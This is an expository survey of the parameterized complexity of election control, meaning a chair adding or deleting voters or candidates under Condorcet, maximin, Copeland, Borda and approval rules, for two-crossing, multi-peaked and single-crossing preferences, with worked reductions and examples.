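The single-crossing condition can be relaxed in a similar way. An election is two-crossing if the voters can be ordered so that the preference between any two candidates switches at most twice along the order. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, in *Voting in Two-Crossing Elections*, motivate this definition with politics in which the far left and the far right both oppose a proposal that the centre supports, so preferences switch twice from left to right. If voters and candidates are points on a circle and voters prefer nearer candidates, the election is two-crossing.

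Two-crossing preferences allow each pair of candidates to switch order up to twice along the voter ordering, instead of once, and this removes the guarantee of a Condorcet winner. For example, the votes abc, bca and cab, in that order, form a Condorcet cycle in which a and b switch twice and the other pairs only once. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove that any set of pairwise margins that can arise in an unrestricted election can also arise in a two-crossing one, where a margin is the number of voters on one side of a contest minus the number on the other.

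The construction starts with a voter order that moves from one ranking to its reverse and back, one swap of neighbouring candidates at a time. For any two candidates c and d, it contains two voters who both prefer c to d and disagree about every other pair, such as voters with the rankings abcd and cdba. Adding a copy of each raises c's margin over d by two and leaves all other margins unchanged. The copies stand next to their originals, so the election remains two-crossing. Repeating this step lets us reach any margins we like.

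Any rule that depends only on margins is therefore as hard to evaluate in two-crossing elections as in general. Finding the winners under Kemeny's rule, for example, stays NP-hard, and so does voter control. Candidate control problems that are NP-hard in general under Copeland^α, maximin or Borda also stay NP-hard in two-crossing elections, because these rules depend only on margins, and adding or deleting candidates doesn't change the margins between the others.

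Voter control is different because the chair adds or deletes whole ballots rather than margins. Under the Condorcet rule, control by deleting voters remains easy, because Constantinescu and Wattenhofer give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the smallest number of voters who must leave to make a given candidate the Condorcet winner.

The algorithm tries each number s of voters who could stay. For each rival c, more than half of these s voters must prefer p to c. In a two-crossing order, the voters who prefer p to c form either one block or two blocks at the two ends. If they form two blocks, the voters who prefer c to p form a single block in the middle, and the algorithm instead requires that fewer than half of the s voters come from this block. Every constraint then counts voters in one unbroken block, so the constraint matrix is totally unimodular, as for single-peaked approval ballots,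 and linear programming finds a solution in whole numbers. The same argument works for adding voters, since the registered voters only change how many more supporters p needs against each rival.

Voter control under the Condorcet rule therefore stays easy when a pair of candidates may switch twice, as it does with more axes or greater width, even though a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed before the chair intervenes. For pairs that may switch three or more times, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer leave open how hard it is to compute these deletion numbers and to recognise such elections.

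## Is control easier when the chair may change only a few voters or candidates?

A chair who cannot add or delete thousands of voters unnoticed may still manage a handful. Trying every set of R changes among n voters or candidates takes about n^R steps, which is polynomial for each fixed R. For n = 1,000, a computer that checks a billion sets per second would need these times:

| Budget R | Sets of exactly R | Time |
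|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | half a millisecond |
| 5 | about 8 × 10¹² | over two hours |
| 10 | about 3 × 10²³ | about eight million years |

Fixing the budget R always makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but fixing the number of peaks does not, since voter control under maximin is NP-hard with three peaks. The important question about the budget is whether a fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) algorithm can remove R from the exponent of n.

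### Which hardness proofs survive a small budget

A proof that control is W[1]-hard in the budget must start from a problem that is W[1]-hard for some parameter, and the budget in the reduction must depend only on that parameter. Many NP-hardness proofs start from problems that are unsuitable for this, such as Exact Cover by 3-Sets, in which κ triples must cover 3κ items. If κ = 5, there are only 15 items and at most 455 different triples, so the problem is easy however many triples are listed.

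The proof that voter control under Borda is NP-hard for single-peaked preferences does not establish hardness for small budgets. Its elections for adding voters have 6κ + 1 candidates, where κ is the budget, and Borda control is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates, so these elections are easy when the budget is small. For unrestricted preferences, voter control under Borda is hard when parameterized by the budget, but whether this also holds for single-peaked preferences seems to be open.

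Hitting Set, by contrast, is W[2]-hard when parameterized by K, the number of items to choose. The reduction by Bartholdi and colleagues turns K into the number of candidates the chair may add, so control by adding candidates under plurality is W[2]-hard in that number when preferences are unrestricted. Yang and Guo credit this result to Liu and colleagues, and the corresponding result for deleting candidates to Betzler and Uhlmann.

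### Deleting candidates under plurality

For this problem, the difficulty rises step by step with the number of peaks.

| Peaks per voter | Deleting candidates under plurality |
|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time |
| 2 | NP-complete |
| 3 or more | W[1]-hard in the budget |
| no restriction | W[2]-hard in the budget |

Yang and Guo proved the entry for three peaks by a reduction from Independent Set, the problem of finding κ points in a network no two of which are linked. (This is the problem of finding κ people who all know one another, with links and missing links swapped.)

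Each point becomes a candidate. The other candidates are p, two strong rivals a and b, and κ reserves for each rival. The axis runs from b's reserves through b, p, a and a's reserves to the points. The chair may delete κ candidates. If the network has e links, the voters are:

- 2e who rank p first
- 2e − 1 who rank a first and then a's reserves
- 2e + κ − 1 who rank b first and then b's reserves
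- for each point, two who rank it first, one with p second and the other with a second
- for each link, one who ranks its two end points first and a third
- κ + 1 who rank a's first reserve on top, and one who ranks b's first reserve on top

Deleting a point gives one vote to p and one to a. The chair has to delete κ points for p to overtake b, and p is then also one vote ahead of a. But if two of the deleted points are linked, the voter for that link moves to a, and a ties with p.

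Deleting a or b does not help, because the deleted candidate's voters would move to the first reserve, then to the next. The chair would have to delete a rival and all κ reserves, one candidate more than the budget allows.

Take three points in a row with links between neighbours, and let κ = 2.

| Points deleted | p | a | b | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
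| 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Only the unlinked pair makes p the sole winner.

The voter for a link needs three peaks, because the link's two end points and a may lie in three separate places on the axis. This proof therefore does not work with two peaks, and it seems to be open whether a small budget helps in that case. A reduction from Hitting Set would need voters who can rank an arbitrary set of items on top. Voters with three peaks cannot do this, because their top candidates form at most three intervals of the axis.

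### Adding voters who overlap

Under rules that compare candidates head to head, voter control is also W[1]-hard with respect to the budget, even when preferences have very few peaks. *How Hard is Control in Multi-Peaked Elections* (Yang and Guo, 2015) announced these results, and *A Deep Exploration of the Complexity Border of Strategic Voting Problems* (Yang, 2015) gives full proofs.

| Rule | Goal | Adding voters | Deleting voters |
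|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | constructive | W[1]-hard from three peaks | W[1]-hard from four peaks |
| Condorcet | destructive | easy for any preferences | easy for any preferences |
| Maximin | both | W[1]-hard from three peaks | W[1]-hard from four peaks |
| Copeland^α, every α | both | W[1]-hard from three peaks | W[1]-hard from four peaks |

Liu and colleagues had already proved W[1]-hardness for Condorcet and maximin with unrestricted preferences, but their elections need more peaks.

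The new proofs start from a problem about 2-intervals, which are pairs of intervals on a line. The task is to choose κ 2-intervals from a list so that no two intersect, and it is W[1]-hard in κ. With single intervals, a greedy algorithm solves the problem by repeatedly taking the interval that ends first and discarding all those that intersect it. This fails with 2-intervals because a pair that ends early in one place may block many others elsewhere.

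In the election for the Condorcet rule, candidates x₁, x₂, … stand for the end points of the intervals, in order along the line. The axis is q, x₁, x₂, …, p. (The version here leaves out one candidate that the Condorcet proof doesn't need.) For κ of at least 3, the registered voters are:

- 2κ − 3 who rank q > x₁ > x₂ > … > p
- κ who rank p > q > x₁ > x₂ > …

Each 2-interval has one unregistered voter, who ranks the candidates in that 2-interval first, then p, then the remaining x-candidates, and q last. This voter has at most three peaks, one in each interval and one at p. The chair may add κ voters.

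Suppose the chair adds κ voters, and t of them have x in their 2-interval. These t voters prefer x to p, and the other κ − t prefer p to x. Together with the registered voters, p gets 2κ − t votes against x, and x gets 2κ − 3 + t. So p beats x if t is 0 or 1, but loses to x, and therefore loses the election, if t is 2 or more.

For example, let κ = 3 and let there be eight x-candidates and four unregistered voters:

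- A, with x₁, x₂ and x₅
- B, with x₃, x₇ and x₈
- C, with x₄ and x₆
- D, with x₂, x₃ and x₆

| Voters added | p against q | p against x₁ | p against x₂ | p against x₃ | p against x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5–3 | 4–4 | 4–4 | 4–4 | 5–3 |
| A, B and D | 6–3 | 5–4 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 6–3 |
| A, B and C | 6–3 | 5–4 | 5–4 | 5–4 | 5–4 |

If the chair adds A, B and D, p loses to x₂, where D overlaps with A, and to x₃, where D overlaps with B. If the chair adds only A and B, p ties with every candidate in their 2-intervals. If the chair adds A, B and C, whose 2-intervals do not overlap, p beats all nine rivals. The chair therefore has to find κ such voters, and the registered votes do not help identify them.

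For maximin, Yang changes only the number of voters who rank q first. Every unregistered voter ranks q last, so q's score stays fixed, and p can match or beat it only if no two added voters overlap. The x-candidates always score too little to affect the result. The chair can therefore stop q from winning only by helping p, so the same election also proves that destructive control is hard.

Copeland^α needs one more step. Candidate q beats every x-candidate, so if p beats q but loses a single contest, the two have the same score. A chair who needs only a tie for first place would then succeed even though two added voters overlap. Yang prevents this by putting several candidates in every overlap, so that p loses points against each of them. For α between 0 and 1, the construction puts 1/(1 − α) extra candidates, rounded up, into each smallest overlap, or 2 for α = 0.5 and 10 for α = 0.9.

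### Why deleting voters takes a fourth peak

Voters the chair doesn't delete still vote, unlike those the chair doesn't add, and they would shift p's contests with the x-candidates by different amounts. Yang cancels this effect by giving each 2-interval two voters, both of whom rank q first. One then ranks the x-candidates outside the 2-interval, then p, then those inside it. The other ranks those inside, then p, then those outside. In each contest between p and an x-candidate, the two voters therefore give each side one vote.

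For n 2-intervals, the election also has n − 1 voters who rank all the x-candidates first, then p, then q, and n − κ + 2 voters who rank p first, q second and the x-candidates below them. Candidate p trails q by κ − 1 votes, so the chair must use the whole budget of κ on voters who prefer q to p.

Suppose the chair deletes κ voters who each rank p above only the candidates inside their 2-interval. Each deletion removes a supporter of p against those candidates and an opponent of p against the others. As before, p beats an x-candidate only if at most one of the deleted voters' 2-intervals contains it. Deleting a voter of the other kind removes a supporter of p against nearly every x-candidate, so any further deletion would remove a second supporter against at least one of them.

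With the 2-intervals A to D and κ = 3, the election has 14 voters. Candidate p starts with 6 votes to q's 8 and ties with every x-candidate at 7. If the chair deletes the right voters for A, B and C, p beats all nine rivals by 6 votes to 5. If the chair chooses D instead of C, p loses to x₂ and x₃ by 5 votes to 6.

The fourth peak comes from the balancing voters, who have a peak at q, one in each of their two intervals and one at p. Here every voter takes part in every contest, so a ballot that stays in the election must be balanced by others. Under r-approval, by contrast, deletion becomes hard with one fewer peak than addition.

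### The cases with two peaks

In 2015, Yang and Guo listed voter control with two peaks as open for Condorcet, maximin and Copeland^α, along with deleting voters with three peaks. Yang partly settled these questions in 2020. His proofs for elections whose candidates can be split into k parts, with single-peaked preferences within each part, also apply to voters with k peaks. Voter control under maximin and Copeland^α is therefore NP-hard with two peaks, and deleting voters under Condorcet is NP-hard with three.

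These proofs do not show whether control is still hard when the budget is small. They start from the version of Exact Cover with 3κ items and 3κ triples, whose size is bounded in terms of κ, so a small budget also means a small election. It seems to be unknown whether any of the three rules allows an FPT algorithm for voters with two peaks. For the Condorcet rule, even NP-hardness appears to be open.

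### Why short ballots help

Under r-approval, a small budget makes control by adding or deleting voters easier. Yang and Guo proved that both problems are FPT in the budget for every fixed r, even with unrestricted preferences. The NP-hardness that begins at r = 4 for adding and r = 3 for deleting therefore arises only when the budget is large.

Their proof for 4-approval with three peaks shows why. It starts from Independent Set in networks where no point has more than three links, and the budget equals κ, the number of mutually unlinked points to find. Each time we pick a point and discard its neighbours, we use up at most four points, so a network with at least 4κ points always contains κ unlinked ones. Smaller networks can be searched completely when κ is small, so this version of Independent Set is hard only when κ is large.

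To make p win by deleting voters, the chair has to take votes from every rival who has at least as many votes as p. Each deleted ballot takes a vote from at most r of these rivals, so R deletions cannot be enough if there are more than rR of them. Otherwise, the chair can sort the ballots that do not approve p by which of these rivals they approve, and treat ballots of the same kind as interchangeable. For r = 3 and R = 4, there are at most 12 such rivals and 298 useful kinds of ballot. The chair then has at most about 340 million combinations to check, however many voters there are.

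Adding voters is harder, because a ballot that approves p also gives a vote to r − 1 rivals. As before, the chair can assume that exactly R voters who approve p join, if there are that many, and this fixes p's final score. Each rival can then gain only a limited number of votes, and the chair must choose R ballots that respect all these limits. When every limit is 1, this is the set packing problem of finding R sets from a list such that no two share an element. Jia, Zhang and Chen found an FPT algorithm for set packing with sets of fixed size, and Yang and Guo extended it to larger limits.

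The algorithm first adds ballots greedily until no more fit. If it has R ballots, it is done. Otherwise, the ballots it has added contain fewer than rR rivals in total. Every ballot in a successful set must contain at least one of those rivals, because otherwise the algorithm could have added it. So the algorithm guesses one such rival for each of the R ballots and tries to complete the ballots from the list. Whenever it gets stuck, some unfinished ballot must contain another rival from the ballots it has just completed, and it guesses which rival.

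Suppose the chair wants to add two ballots under 4-approval, and each rival can gain at most one vote. Each unregistered voter approves p together with {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} or {b, f, g}. If the greedy step picks {a, b, c}, neither of the other ballots can be added, because each shares a rival with it. The algorithm finds the solution, {a, d, e} and {b, f, g}, when it guesses a as the shared rival for one ballot and b for the other.

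Each guess fills one place on a ballot, so the number of guesses depends only on r and R, but it grows very fast. The bound is (rR)^(rR) times a polynomial, and for r = 4 and R = 5 the first factor is about 10²⁶. Trying all sets of five voters is quicker unless there are several hundred thousand voters to choose from. The result shows that the budget need not be in the exponent of n, but it doesn't give the chair a practical method.

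### Why long ballots do not

Under approval voting, a voter may approve any number of candidates. Deleting one ballot can therefore take votes from any number of rivals, so a small budget no longer implies that p has few dangerous rivals.

The W[2]-hardness of deleting voters follows from Set Cover, which is W[2]-hard in the number K of sets we may use. We let the items be p's rivals. For each set, we add a voter who approves its items, and we then add voters who each approve a single candidate until all candidates have the same score. Every rival must lose a vote, so the chair needs K ballots that together contain all the items. Deleting a ballot with a single item is never better than deleting the ballot of a set that contains that item.

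Adding voters seems to be just as hard. Bui and colleagues reduce from Set Cover, using an election in which each unregistered voter approves every candidate outside one of the sets. In this election, p wins alone exactly when the sets of the added voters cover all the items. The number of sets allowed in the cover becomes the number of voters the chair may add, so the reduction proves W[2]-hardness, which is stronger than the W[1]-hardness that Yang and Guo credit to Liu and colleagues.

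Some of this hardness appears once ballots may consist of three stretches of the axis, because the 2-interval problem also reduces to adding voters under approval voting. The reduction has κ − 2 registered voters who approve every x-candidate but not p, and unregistered voters who each approve p and the candidates in their 2-interval. After the chair adds κ of the unregistered voters, p has κ votes, and each x-candidate has κ − 2 plus one for each added ballot that contains it. If two of the added 2-intervals overlap, some x-candidate therefore at least ties with p. Adding voters is thus W[1]-hard in the budget with three stretches per ballot, while the greedy algorithm solves it for any budget with one stretch.

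### Single-crossing elections

No W[1]-hardness result seems to be known for adding or deleting individual voters or candidates in single-crossing elections. Under plurality and Condorcet these problems are in P, so the size of the budget hardly matters, and for Borda even NP-hardness is open. The 2-interval elections cannot provide such a result, for the same reason that Yang's Borda elections cannot. If three voters' 2-intervals are pairwise disjoint, each of the three is the only one of them who prefers some x-candidate to p, which cannot happen in a single-crossing election. Every successful choice of three or more voters in the reduction contains three such voters.

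Control does become hard when voters join in arbitrary bundles, even with only two candidates, as Bulteau and colleagues showed. *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (2017) reports that deleting bundles, and both destructive versions, are also intractable with two candidates when parameterized by the budget. The difficulty comes from how the bundles overlap, not from the voters' preferences. If the bundles are disjoint, their effects add up, and a destructive chair can take each rival in turn and choose the bundles that help that rival most. A constructive chair must beat all rivals at once, and this problem remains intractable when parameterized by the budget, even with disjoint bundles.

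### When other numbers are small

Under plurality, a small electorate also limits how many candidates the chair can usefully add. Added candidates who receive no votes don't affect the result, so with n voters the chair never needs to add more than n candidates. An algorithm that is FPT in the budget would therefore also be FPT in the number of voters, but the reverse need not hold. In *Elections with Few Voters*, Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues (2014) studied candidate control with the number of voters as the parameter and found that its complexity varies much more across voting rules and types of control than it does with many voters.

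*On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) considers a chair who may delete nearly all the voters, under two procedures that parliaments use. In the amendment procedure, candidates enter in a fixed order, called the agenda, and the winner of each head-to-head contest meets the next candidate. The first candidate on the agenda must beat all the others to win, so making this candidate win is the same as constructive control under the Condorcet rule. Making the first candidate win by deleting voters is W[1]-hard, and making the last candidate win this way is W[2]-hard, whether the parameter is the number of voters deleted or the number remaining.

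Yang allows unrestricted preferences, but much of this hardness disappears when preferences are single-peaked, because the amendment procedure elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Counting the voters whose peaks are to the left of p, at p and to the right of p then solves the chair's problem, except when the final number of voters is even and p can win through a tie.
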